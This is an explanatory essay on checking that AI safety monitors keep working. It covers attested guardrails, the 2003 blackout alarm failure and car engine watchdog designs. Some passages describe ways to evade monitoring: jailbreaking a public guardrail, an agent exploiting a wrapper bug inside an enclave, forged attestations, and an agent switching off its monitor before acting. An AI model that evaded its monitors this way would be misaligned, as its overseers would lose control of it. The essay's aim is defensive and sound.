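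Newer hardware can run the classifier inside the protected area. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a set-up in which a user checks signed reports from both the processor and the GPU, so that the protected area includes the model's weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts the overhead of Nvidia's version of this protection at under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the same size as Llama Guard 3.

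### Linking a reply to an audit

An outsider may also want evidence that the model behind a service did well in an audit. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to provide this evidence when the auditor and the provider don't trust each other. The provider loads an encrypted model into an enclave, and the auditor loads encrypted test code and data. Neither can see the other's material. The enclave runs the tests and publishes a signed result that identifies the model by its hash.

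Later, a second enclave serves users. It won't start if the provider loads a model with a different hash. Each reply comes with a signed document linking the model, the audit result, the prompt and the response. An auditor could presumably test a guardrail's classifier this way too, using harmful prompts the provider had never seen and so couldn't tune the classifier to catch.

The prototype ran a compressed Llama 3.1 model on ordinary processors in a Nitro enclave and produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) a second, against 202 on a GPU without an enclave. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors without one, and $0.12 on the GPU, so the enclave cost about 2.2 times as much as the similar processors and 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives the second ratio as 21.7, but that figure matches the cost of the processors without an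 enclave relative to the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs with built-in protection to cut the overhead to perhaps a factor of five. Their published protocols leave out replay prevention, which they say a real system would need.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is an alternative that doesn't depend on trusted hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the classifier's weights without revealing them. For each verdict, it computes a proof that those weights, applied to the given input, produce that verdict. Anyone can check the proof, and a provider that used a different classifier would have practically no chance of producing a valid one.

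A proof takes milliseconds to seconds to check but far longer to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a proving time of 803 seconds on a data-centre GPU for one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. If the time scales with model size, one Llama Guard 3 verdict on a text of that length would take about eight minutes to prove, compared with a tenth of a second for an attestation document. This estimate could soon be out of date. The paper also lists a vendor's claim of proving 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model, though the claim comes from a blog post that was not peer reviewed.

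Proving only a random sample of responses would reduce the cost. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) estimated that this would add 4% to the price of an image-classification service in one example. If a provider skips its guardrail on 1% of responses, an auditor who demands proofs for 299 randomly chosen responses has a 95% chance of picking at least one that the provider can't prove. At eight minutes each, the proofs would take about 40 hours on one GPU, which is practical for a monthly audit. The provider would have to commit to all its inputs and verdicts before the auditor chose the sample, because otherwise it could run the guardrail afterwards on only the chosen responses.

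*FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design that produces proofs in the background, so that users don't wait for them. A proof that arrives after the response can reveal that a provider skipped a check, but it can't stop the response. This is still research. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs, and attributed this to the resources needed to produce them for large models.

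A zero-knowledge proof also doesn't show whether the committed classifier works well. Some researchers have tried to prove a classifier's accuracy too, but *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) points out that one well-known scheme, zkCNN, lacks a definition of the security its accuracy proof provides.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Jin and colleagues write that their proof "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety". In their tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe messages, and 41% of its flags were wrong. The other 46% could have reached a user with valid proof that the guardrail ran. Operators can measure this weakness with test prompts but not with attestation.

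Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can test prompts against a private copy until it fails to detect the agent's misleading answers. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that jailbreaks its guardrail and gives false advice while still presenting valid proof that the guardrail ran. They recommend that users accept proofs only for guardrails that researchers have tested and agreed on as best practice. That would rule out the worst guardrails, but a developer could still test prompts against the best one.

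They also warn that the unmeasured agent might exploit a bug in the wrapper to run its own commands inside the enclave. The measurement wouldn't change, because it covers the code as the platform loaded it. Their remedy is to let developers supply only prompts, not executable code. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) presents a system called AEGIS, which instead attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within the limits of its authorised job. *ClawGuard*, several of whose authors work at Sahara AI, describes its software as a research prototype.

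Each attestation document covers a single response, so a developer could attest one bot while running an unguarded copy elsewhere. A user can notice when a response arrives without proof, but an auditor who receives a month's documents can't tell whether other responses were sent without one. The auditor therefore still needs an independent count of responses.

Attackers can also compromise the hardware that signs attestations. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes using equipment costing under $1,000 to extract signing keys from fully updated Intel servers, then using the keys to forge attestations for programs running outside any enclave. The attack requires physical access, and Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope. A developer who rents a machine from AWS can't easily get that access, but a large AI company running enclaves in its own data centre can. The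 company's attestations are therefore weaker evidence unless somebody else controls the building.

Finally, someone has to act on the result. The wrapper can block a response by itself, but if a monitor only raises alarms, attestation would show that it raised one, not that an engineer read it. Users also have to check the attestation, and few will compare hashes by hand after every message. Their chat software could do this for them and hide any response without a valid, recent attestation document. The check would fail closed on the user's own device, where the developer can't switch it off.

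## The alarm failure behind the 2003 North American blackout

Chat software that hides any response without a valid document treats missing evidence as a fault. Electricity control rooms in the American Midwest had no such rule for their alarms on 14 August 2003, when a blackout cut off about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. Parts of the United States waited four days for power. The blackout began just after 16:00, but the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, had stopped nearly two hours earlier without the operators knowing.

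The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives a detailed timeline. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and tripped, meaning protective equipment disconnected them. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. At 16:05:57 another line, Sammis-Star, tripped under the load and started a cascade too fast to stop by hand. By 16:13, more than 500 generating units had shut down.

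### How the alarms stopped

FirstEnergy's energy management system collected readings from power plants and substations. It sounded an alarm when a line tripped or a measurement passed its limit. Nobody can watch every reading on a large grid at once, so operators relied on the alarms to direct their attention.

The last valid alarm came in at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up until its input buffers overflowed. The rest of the system kept collecting correct readings and sending them to neighbouring grid operators. FirstEnergy's own operators could have checked those readings screen by screen, but had no reason to think they needed to.

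GE Energy, which made the software, found the cause weeks later. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), two processes had simultaneously gained write access to the same data structure, an error called a race condition. This corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an infinite loop. The error could occur only within a window of milliseconds, and GE's engineers had to slow the system down to reproduce it. A GE manager said that customers had run the software for more than three million hours without triggering the bug, and doubted that more testing would have found it.

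The Register reported that the bug was found about eight weeks after the blackout, while FirstEnergy's spokesman said late October in CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure*. GE then sent a fix to more than 100 other customers. A consultant quoted in the CRN article suggested that the bug surfaced after three lines had short-circuited. The official timeline contradicts this, because the first of those lines went out for good 51 minutes after the last alarm.

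A run-time check would only have had to detect that alarms had stopped, not find the bug. FirstEnergy's alarms had failed before, and one employee told investigators that this was not unusual. But the system had no function for telling operators when the alarms failed.

### Why the backup failed too

FirstEnergy kept a spare server running, ready to take over from any other. The alarm program had been stalled for 27 minutes when the server hosting it failed at 14:41. The server's programs moved automatically to the spare, including the alarm program, which was still stalled. The spare failed 13 minutes later.

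This kind of failover protects against a broken machine. Here the fault was in the program and its data, so the transfer carried it to the backup. This was a common-cause failure, a risk that designers of car engine controllers try to quantify. The coding agent's company could have the same problem if a malformed log record made its classifier hang, and a second classifier took over the queue, reached the same record and hung too. The company could avoid this by setting the suspect record aside, starting the second classifier on the rest of the queue and telling an engineer which record still needs scoring.

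The failover also started late because it responded to the loss of a server, and the server kept running for 27 minutes after the alarms failed.

At 15:08, technical staff restarted the first server. The start-up diagnostics confirmed that the computer and all expected processes were running, so the staff believed they had fixed the problem. But a process stuck in an infinite loop also counts as running, and the alarms were still frozen. Nobody asked the control room whether alarms were arriving again, and a single test alarm would have shown that they were not.

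Restarting one server did not restore the alarms, which came back only after FirstEnergy shut down and restarted the whole system early the next morning. Corrupted data may have survived on the other computers, since GE's fix included a tool for repairing damaged alarm logs.

### The signs that reached people

FirstEnergy's staff received many signs of trouble before anyone in the control room reported that the system had failed.

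| Time | Sign | Who received it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:20–14:25 | Remote terminals at substations stopped working | Technical staff, by automatic page; an operator, by phone | No sign that anyone linked it to the alarms |
| 14:32 | American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility, reported that a shared line had tripped and reconnected | Operator | Had no alarm for it and did not pursue it |
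| 14:41 and 14:54 | Both servers failed | Technical staff, by automatic page | Restarted one server without telling the operators |
| From 14:54 | Screens took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of one to three; strip charts went flat | Operators | No sign that anyone reported the charts |
| 15:19 | AEP confirmed that the line had tripped | Operator | Replied that he had no alarms and saw no problem |
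| 15:35–15:36 | Power plants, another FirstEnergy control centre and the regional coordinator called about disturbances | Operators | Suspected a fault on somebody else's system |

At 15:42, an operator told the technical staff that nothing seemed to be updating and that "we've got something seriously sick". This was 88 minutes after the last alarm, and according to FirstEnergy, the technical staff hadn't heard of an alarm problem before then. One operator's log mentions the loss of alarms at 14:14, but he may have written the entry later.

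The automatic pages worked as designed, but they reported the server failures to the technical staff who repaired the servers. These staff would have known that losing both servers meant losing the alarms, but the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found no indication that they passed this on, either when they started work or when they finished. An alert can therefore reach someone promptly and still fail if that person doesn't know who else relies on the broken part.

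FirstEnergy's operators heard from outsiders that lines were tripping, but they trusted their own screens, which showed no alarms. That would have been reasonable if the alarms had been working. The missing alarms also misled AEP. At 15:20, just after FirstEnergy's operator had said he saw no problem, AEP decided to treat its own correct readings from the substation as a "fluke".

The strip charts were also misleading because their paper kept scrolling while the pens repeated the last value they had received, so a frozen chart still looked active. To detect the failure, an operator would have had to notice that the line was flatter than real measurements ever are.

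### The regional coordinator's missing trigger

FirstEnergy's second line of defence was the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw grid reliability across the region. MISO used a state estimator, a program that combines live measurements with a mathematical model of the network to calculate voltages and power flows. Another program used the results to simulate the loss of one more line or power plant and warn of any overloads that would follow.

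The estimator normally ran every five minutes. At about 12:15 its result had too large an error, because its model showed a line as in service when it was out. An analyst switched off the automatic trigger to investigate, corrected the model and got a good result at 13:00. He then went to lunch without switching the trigger back on.

A colleague noticed at about 14:40. By then a line in southern Ohio, Stuart-Atlanta, had been out since 14:02. The model still had it in service, so the estimator could not reach a solution. A MISO operator mistakenly insisted that the line was working, and it took a call to a neighbouring grid operator at about 15:29 to settle the matter. The estimator was back in full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade. (The report's chapter on computer security gives slightly different times, with the trigger going off at 12:40 and back on at 14:44.)

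Nobody had turned the estimator's trigger back on after maintenance. The estimator hadn't crashed, and it gave correct answers when the analyst ran it by hand. An alarm set to go off when the last result was more than 15 minutes old would have sounded at about 13:15. With the trigger back on, the estimator would have run normally until the Stuart-Atlanta line tripped at 14:02, and within minutes of that it would have failed to find a solution. MISO would then have had almost an hour to correct the model before FirstEnergy lost its first line. A trigger that came back on by itself after half an hour would also have worked. A similar time limit on permission to switch off an AI monitor might work too.

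MISO was also receiving correct data from FirstEnergy. MISO's screens showed that circuit breakers had opened, but operators had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and they missed the alarms. MISO still considered its estimator under development, so even a working trigger might not have led to a warning.

### The rule that followed

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force made 46 recommendations, several of which concerned the monitoring failure. It recommended that independent experts test control systems every year, and that operators and technical staff train to recognise when automated systems are not working properly. It also recommended that technical staff at FirstEnergy and MISO not change how well a monitoring tool works unless the operators who use it know and agree, a rule that applies directly to the disabled trigger.

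A specific duty to monitor the alarms took much longer. It came from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. NERC (2015) traces the standards project to 2009, as a response to the work of a task force on real-time tools. When NERC filed the proposed standards, it listed the blackout report among the documents it had considered. The US energy regulator issued its order on the standards on 22 September 2016, thirteen years after the blackout (NERC, *Revisions to the Violation Risk Factors*, 2016).

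Requirement R4 of NERC's *TOP-010-1* applies to transmission operators, which run the high-voltage lines, and to balancing authorities, which balance supply and demand. Each must have an "alarm process monitor" that notifies its system operators when the alarm processor has failed. Requirement R3 of NERC's *IRO-018-1(i)* places the same duty on reliability coordinators such as MISO. TOP-010-1 also has a later version marked (i), and NERC may well renumber both standards again.

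R4 names the people who must receive the notification, so a page to the technical staff alone would not have satisfied it. However, R4 sets no deadline for the notification. Under NERC's *TOP-010-1(i)*, a company can demonstrate compliance with operator logs, computer printouts or system specifications. A specification shows only that somebody designed a monitor. A log entry from a recent test, in which staff deliberately stalled the alarm processor and the operators received the warning, would be much stronger evidence.

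NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives heartbeat and watchdog monitors as examples of ways to monitor an alarm processor. The monitor can be a separate system or an application inside the system it watches. The second draft of the standard dropped the word "independent", which NERC calls a clarification. The standard still requires that the monitor not fail at the same time as the alarm processor, and that a stall in the processor not bring the monitor down.

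That is a sensible minimum, but it allows a weak design. A monitor on the same server would have kept running when the alarm program stalled at 14:14, and would have had 27 minutes to warn the operators before the server failed. But nobody would have received a warning sent through the stalled alarm program. A small separate computer with its own light and buzzer would have avoided both problems.

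The heartbeat also has to come from the main part of the alarm program, because a separate part could have kept sending it while the main part was looping. A better design would send the alarm program a harmless test event every minute and check that the alarm appears on the operators' screens.

### What such a monitor would have changed

If FirstEnergy had sent a test event through its alarm system every minute, with an alert after two misses, its operators would have known by about 14:16 that their alarms had stopped working. That was 49 minutes before the first of the three lines went out and 110 minutes before the cascade. They could then have checked readings by hand, asked MISO to watch their lines and taken AEP's call seriously.

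An early warning would also have made the repair easier. After 15:42, the operators discussed restarting the whole system but decided against it because the grid was already precarious and a restart would have temporarily left them with even less information. They might have accepted that risk at 14:16, when all three lines were still in service.

The monitor would not have detected wrong data in a system that was running normally. MISO had another tool that watched important groups of lines, and it ran all afternoon, so its heartbeat would have looked normal. But after FirstEnergy's Harding-Chamberlin line tripped at 15:05, the tool's model still counted that line as available. It gave no warning that losing the Hanna-Juniper line, which tripped at 15:32, would cause an overload.

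Other requirements in the same standard address part of this problem by making companies set criteria for the quality of their data and analysis. NERC suggests flagging values that are out of range, unchanged for a set time or entered by hand, and checking whether calculations converge. Such checks could have caught the frozen strip charts. A line wrongly marked "in service" is harder to catch because the value looks valid, but it will conflict with power flows measured elsewhere. Such a conflict kept MISO's estimator from solving, so the failure was evidence that the model was wrong.

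An alarm monitor also can't make people act. FirstEnergy lost a large generating unit at 13:31, while its alarms still worked, and did not analyse whether the grid could withstand another loss. Some of its staff knew from 15:42 that the alarms had failed, but in the 24 minutes before the cascade the company did not declare an emergency or cut off any customers to reduce demand. Investigators calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's total demand that afternoon, could have prevented the wider blackout if done before 16:05:57. The company had no automatic way to cut this demand, and its operators had never trained for such an emergency on a simulator.

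NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to the decisions and inaction of people and organisations, and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. But one of those decisions was to run an alarm system that had failed before, with nothing to tell the operators when it failed again.

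## Self-checking in car engine controllers

A test alarm every minute would have shown FirstEnergy's operators that their alarms had stopped. In cars, a small separate chip runs a similar test on the engine controller many times a second. It sends the controller a question, checks the answer, and cuts power to the throttle if too many answers are wrong.

The test protects against a car accelerating by itself. In older cars, the accelerator pedal pulled a cable that opened the throttle, a flap that lets air into the engine. In newer ones, sensors measure the pedal's position and a computer moves the flap with an electric motor, so a computer fault could open it while the driver's foot is off the pedal. Audi, BMW, Porsche, Volkswagen and Daimler compared their protections against this and found them nearly identical. *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (Whiteberry, 2019) reports that the companies then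 agreed on a common design, E-Gas, which other carmakers and suppliers can use without legal or patent worries.

E-Gas covers four hazards: unintended acceleration, unintended braking, failure to accelerate when the driver asks, and failure to brake when the driver asks. As Whiteberry explains, only unintended acceleration gets a safety rating, ASIL B. ASIL ratings come from ISO 26262, the international standard for safety-related electronics in cars, and run from A to D, with D the most demanding. The other three hazards need only ordinary quality management.

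Failing closed is easier for the controller because reducing the engine's torque (the turning force that drives the wheels) is nearly always the safer error. Under the E-Gas guidelines, the controller should still react in stages and may stop the engine only when no milder reaction would keep the car controllable.

### Three levels

Level 1 is the software that runs the engine. It reads the pedal and calculates how far to open the throttle.

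Level 2 is a second program that checks the first. It receives the sensor readings separately, uses them to work out how much torque the engine should be producing, and compares that with the actual torque. If the actual torque is too high, level 2 can switch off the output stages, the circuits that drive the throttle motor. E-Gas calls for the two levels to be developed independently, so that one design mistake doesn't affect both in the same way.

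The level 1 and level 2 programs run on the same processor, so a fault in its memory or arithmetic may cause level 1 to command too much torque and level 2 to fail to detect the error. Level 3 therefore checks the processor. *Method and arrangement for the mutual monitoring of control units* (Bauer, 2003), a patent held by the car supplier Bosch, puts part of level 3 on the processor itself, where it tests components such as the memory and the converters that turn sensor voltages into numbers. The rest is on the separate monitoring chip.

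In an AI system, the agent corresponds to level 1, its safety monitor to level 2 and the run-time checks on the monitor to level 3. Texas Instruments (2023), which makes processors for engine controllers, considers the three-level design suitable for other uses if its diagnosis, timing and robustness fit the new task. IAV's *Autonomous vehicles can rely on these chassis functions* describes a version for steering and other chassis functions. An AI monitor has a harder job than level 2 of an engine controller, because level 2 can compare two torque values, while a classifier has to decide whether a command is malicious.

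### Questions and answers

The exchange between the monitoring chip and the processor has four steps:

1. The chip selects a question and sends it to the processor.
2. The level 2 programs run on simulated data that go with the question.
3. Level 3 software on the processor combines their results into one answer and sends it back.
4. The chip compares the answer with the one it expects.

*System and method for the monitoring of a measurement and control device* (Haas, Frank and Meier, 2005), another Bosch patent, gives 40 milliseconds as a typical length for one exchange. In the patent's example, the chip switches off the output stages and resets the controller if no answer arrives within about 10 milliseconds.

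A heartbeat would be a simpler check. *Requirements on Health Monitoring*, a specification from the car software industry partnership AUTOSAR, defines an "alive counter" that tracks how often a program reports from a given checkpoint. A normal count shows that the program reached the checkpoint as often as expected, but this can happen even when the processor is adding wrongly or other parts of the program have stopped.

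A correct answer is stronger evidence because the processor can produce it only by running the level 2 programs and getting the right results. *Method and apparatus for monitoring the control of operational sequences* (Haag and Fischer, 2002) describes a sequence monitor that also contributes part of each answer, so skipping a step can make the answer wrong. Changing the question exposes a processor that keeps repeating an old answer. If the chip chose at random among 16 questions with different answers, a processor that always gave the same one would be wrong 15 times in 16 on average.

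The exchange tests level 2 only if producing the right answer requires level 2 to work. If a small separate routine looked up the answer in a table, the answer would be right even with level 2 broken, and the exchange would be no better than a heartbeat signal.

The exchange also uses simulated data, so it doesn't show that the real pedal readings are correct. E-Gas uses separate plausibility checks for those, such as comparing two pedal sensors. Manufacturers tend to combine methods for this reason. For example, dSPACE's test computers for car developers have an ordinary watchdog, a question-and-answer mechanism, memory checks and a supply voltage monitor.

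The company with the coding agent could test its classifier in a similar way. Every minute, the company could draw a record at random from a large pool of harmful and harmless examples and check that the classifier gives the right verdict. If half of the examples were harmful, a classifier that scored everything as harmless would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten tests in a row.

### The error counter

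Resetting an engine controller after a single wrong answer would itself be dangerous, since electrical interference can corrupt an answer from a healthy processor. The chip therefore keeps an error counter. In Haas and colleagues' example, a wrong answer adds three points and a right one subtracts one, down to a minimum of zero. The chip resets the controller when the count reaches 13, which from zero takes five wrong answers in a row, or about 200 milliseconds.

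Each wrong answer cancels three right ones, so the count tends to rise only when more than a quarter of the answers are wrong. The count soon falls back after a rare disturbance, but a processor that gives a wrong answer every second or third time will be reset before long.

When the car starts, the count is 11 instead of zero. A single wrong answer then triggers a reset, so a defective controller doesn't run the engine for several exchanges first. A company could likewise stop a newly launched AI workload at the first missed check, then allow more errors once its monitoring has worked for a while.

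The counter would also suit a content filter that is probed every five minutes and normally catches 95% of the probes. If misses are independent, raising an alarm after two in a row would produce about five false alarms a week, whereas the counter would produce one every 18 months. But the counter would take longer to detect real faults: 25 minutes instead of ten if the filter has stopped, and about 13 hours on average instead of two and a half if its catch rate has fallen to 80%.

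### Tests of the chip and the shut-off path

The monitoring chip can break too. If it accepted every answer, the car would drive normally and nobody would notice.

To find such faults, the controller in the design by Haas and colleagues gives wrong answers on purpose and tracks what the chip's counter should read after each one. The chip sends its actual count in place of every 32nd question, so the controller can compare the two counts about every 1.3 seconds. A chip that had stopped detecting wrong answers would soon report a count that was too low. If the counts differ, the controller adds three to another counter, and if they match, it subtracts one.

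Deliberate errors can also make the chip react faster. If the controller gives a wrong answer whenever the error count falls to 7, the count stays close to the limit and a real fault reaches it sooner. Haas and colleagues give the longest reaction time with this method as 120 milliseconds. This is correct only if the chip still tolerates a count of exactly 13, although elsewhere in the patent 13 triggers a reset. However, two random disturbances close together could reset a healthy controller, so they suggest adjusting the count that triggers a deliberate error to the driving situation.

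Bauer's patent avoids the separate chip. The engine controller and another controller in the car, such as the one for the brakes, send each other test questions and check the answers, and each can switch off the other's output stages. This saves money, and both controllers are checked. But if both contain the same faulty routine, each may accept the other's wrong answer.

Finally, the shut-off path itself needs testing, because the controller uses it only in an emergency and a fault there could go unnoticed for years. The E-Gas guidelines require a test of the redundant shut-off paths in each driving cycle, from engine start to engine stop. *EGAS Architecture Concept*, an engineer's guide to the design, recommends testing at start-up, when cutting the power endangers nobody.

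An AI company could similarly test its emergency suspension mechanism every day by using it on a harmless agent and confirming that the agent stopped. OpenAI's planned 30-minute pause would need such a test because the critical alerts that would trigger it, those that nobody dismisses, should be rare.

### Latent faults

A broken monitoring chip causes harm only in combination with a second fault, such as a processor error that opens the throttle. ISO 26262 classes a fault as latent if it can cause harm only together with another fault and neither a safety mechanism nor the driver detects it within a set time. A fault in the monitoring chip is therefore latent if nothing tests the chip and the chip gives no sign of being broken. The deliberate wrong answers test the chip and expose most of its faults.

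The E-Gas guidelines require the car to stay controllable after a single error, even if a latent error is already present.

ISO 26262 uses two metrics to judge whether a design detects enough hardware faults. Let λ be the total failure rate of the safety-related hardware. Let λS be the rate of single-point faults, which can cause harm directly because no safety mechanism covers that part. Let λR be the rate of residual faults, which can cause harm directly because they slip past the mechanism that does cover the part, and let λL be the rate of latent faults. Then

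single-point fault metric = 1 − (λS + λR) ÷ λ

latent-fault metric = 1 − λL ÷ (λ − λS − λR)

| Metric | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Latent-fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |

The standard only recommends the ASIL B values, and sets none for ASIL A.

Suppose a controller's hardware has 1,000 failures per billion hours of operation. Of these, 60 could cause unintended acceleration directly, so the single-point fault metric is 94%. Another 300 would silently disable a protection. The latent-fault metric leaves out the first 60, so it is 1 − 300 ÷ 940, or 68%, which is enough for ASIL B but not for ASIL C. If a new test of the monitoring chip detected 200 of those 300 faults, the metric would rise to 89%.

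The thresholds for latent faults are lower because two faults have to coincide before anyone is hurt. This reasoning is weaker for AI systems. Dangerous hardware faults in an engine controller are very rare, but an agent may attempt something harmful every month, so a harmful attempt may come soon after an AI monitor breaks.

### The average time a monitor is down

The two metrics don't depend on how long a fault stays hidden, but the risk does. Suppose a monitor works just after a test, fails silently at a constant rate λ, and then stays broken until the next test, a time *T* later. The chance that it has failed by time *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is close to λ*t* when λ*t* is small. The average over the whole interval is

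(1 ÷ *T*) ∫ λ*t* d*t*, from 0 to *T* = λ*T* ÷ 2

A failure is equally likely at any point between two tests, so it lasts half an interval on average.

A hypothetical AI monitor fails once every 100 hours. Automatic checks, such as a heartbeat, immediately detect nine out of ten failures, so its diagnostic coverage is 90%. The remaining failures are silent and occur about once every 1,000 hours. With a thorough test every week (168 hours), the monitor is silently down for about 168 ÷ 2,000, or 8.4%, of the time (7.9% by the exact formula). With an hourly test, it is silently down 0.05% of the time.

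If the coding agent does something harmful once a month, weekly tests would leave about one harmful action a year unmonitored, while hourly tests would leave about one every 170 years.

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems from which ISO 26262 derives, uses the same average for functions needed no more than once a year. The average must be below 10% at SIL 1, the lowest safety level, and below 0.1% at SIL 3. This comparison gives only a rough sense of scale, because the coding agent's monitor is needed more than once a year and a safety level involves much more than this one figure.

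The failure rate in this example may be too low. Wu's assistant had 22 silent failures in eight weeks, or one every 61 hours, although they were spread over the whole system rather than one monitor.

Repairs also take time. If there is one failure of any kind every 100 hours and an engineer needs eight hours to fix each one, the monitor is under repair about 8% of the time. The company would know about this downtime, but the agent would still be unmonitored. Hourly tests therefore help much less than the 0.05% figure suggests, unless the monitor restarts automatically or the agent stops until the monitor is back.

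What the test can detect also matters. Suppose the hourly test reveals only 90% of silent failures, and the rest stay hidden until a proof test every three months. The monitor would then be silently down about 10% of the time, which is worse than with a thorough weekly test. Running the hourly test every minute would hardly change this, because the faults it can't detect cause almost all the downtime.

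### Redundancy and shared failures

The company could also run two monitors, either of which can raise the alarm. If they fail independently and the company tests both on the same day, the chance that both are down at time *t* after a test is about (λ*t*)², and the average over the interval is (λ*T*)² ÷ 3. With weekly tests, the average is about 0.94%. This is higher than the 0.7% given by squaring one monitor's average of 8.4%, because both monitors are most likely to be down at the same time, just before the test.

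Common-cause failures break this independence. Engineers usually describe them with a factor β, the share of failures that disable both monitors at once. The average becomes approximately

((1 − β)λ*T*)² ÷ 3 + βλ*T* ÷ 2

If β is 10%, the first term is 0.76% and the second is 0.84%, for a total of 1.6%. Shared failures then account for slightly more than half of the risk, even though nine out of ten failures affect only one monitor.

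| Monitors | Down with weekly tests | Down with hourly tests |
|---|---|---|
| One | 8.4% | 0.05% |
| Two, no shared failures | 0.94% | 0.00003% |
| Two, 10% shared | 1.6% | 0.005% |
| Two, 50% shared | 4.4% | 0.025% |

A third monitor would help little. Even if its failures were otherwise independent, the average would stay above 0.84% with weekly tests because 10% of failures would disable all three. Testing the two monitors alternately, half a week apart, would help about as much and cost less. It would cut the 1.6% to about 0.9%, as long as operators who found one monitor broken immediately checked the other.

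IEC 61508 includes a scoring method that produces values of β between 1% and 10% for sensors, depending on how well designers have separated them. Two AI monitors may well share more than that, because they commonly have these dependencies in common:

- The base model. Two monitors built on it can miss the same attack, and an update from its provider changes both.
- The log feed. If it drops a field, neither monitor receives the text.
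- The cloud region. One outage can stop both monitors and the service that sends their alerts.
- The configuration. One wrong edit to a shared threshold or list of exemptions affects every monitor that reads it.

Choosing models from different companies solves only part of the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they had different designs and came from different companies. The study measured answers to test questions rather than missed attacks, so its 60% isn't a value for β. The finding does suggest that two strong models reading the same transcript provide less redundancy than one might expect from two different models.

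Car engineers try to build backups that work differently from the parts they back up. IAV stresses that a second steering sensor must use different technology from the first, so that the same malfunction is much less likely to affect both. An AI company could come closer to this kind of independence by pairing a model that monitors transcripts with a simple rule applied to network logs. The rule would catch fewer kinds of harm, but it wouldn't fail because a transcript was incomplete or because someone had manipulated a language model into classifying an action as harmless.

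Whether to add a second monitor depends partly on whether the system can stop safely. A self-driving car on a motorway can't just switch itself off when a fault appears. Automotive IQ's *The first level-3 automated vehicle is on the road* explains that such systems generally need two channels with diagnostics, so that one can carry on if the other fails. E-Gas has one main channel with diagnostics, because an engine controller can cut the torque. *EGAS Architecture Concept* rates this cheaper arrangement as safe as two full channels. Most coding agents can stop without harm, so one monitor with good hourly tests and an automatic pause would probably protect them better than two monitors that somebody tests once a week.

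### Faults that are not random

All of these calculations assume that faults occur at random and at a constant rate, as they roughly do in electronic parts during most of their working life. Software doesn't wear out. A programming error is there from the first day and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 call such faults systematic, and both use requirements for design, review and testing, rather than failure rates, to show that these faults are under control.

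*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) shows that a pedestrian detector can fail without any sign of a problem. Yang and Wang built a run-time monitor for a detector in a driving simulator. It checked that anything the detector classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres kept a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 difficult scenes, with rain, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed silently 31 times. The monitor caught 29 of those failures and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenes.

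In the other two scenes, the detector confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule didn't cover this, so the monitor did not react. The two misses make up 6.5% of the failures, but this isn't a random failure rate, because a monitor with the same rule would miss the same scenes every time, and so would a second copy. The formula for average downtime can't represent a monitor that always misses some scenes and works in the others.

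Yang and Wang propose a rule that a pedestrian must never be classified as a statue. This is easy to check in a simulator, which records what each object is. A monitor on the road has no such record, so it would need independent evidence, such as a second sensor that detects a warm, moving body.

Aviation has a similar problem with errors in flight control laws, the rules by which an aircraft's computers move its control surfaces. According to a project for EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, these errors can stay hidden until they take effect, and a monitor detects them well only if it is sufficiently independent of the control law it checks.

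AI monitors have both kinds of fault. Crashes and lost connections are random enough for λ*T* ÷ 2 to give a reasonable estimate of average downtime. But many other failures follow a change, such as a new model, an edited prompt or a different log format. For these, testing after every change is more efficient than testing more often. If changes cause 80% of the hypothetical monitor's silent failures, adding a thorough test five minutes after each change to the weekly tests cuts average downtime from 8.4% to about 1.7%.

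The test interval hardly matters for a classifier's blind spots, which require new probes or a monitor that works in a different way. The formulas also don't cover sabotage, because they assume that the monitor fails independently of when it is needed. If an agent switches its monitor off before doing something harmful, the monitor is down when it is needed, and even an average downtime of 0.05% offers no protection.

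### Standards for AI components

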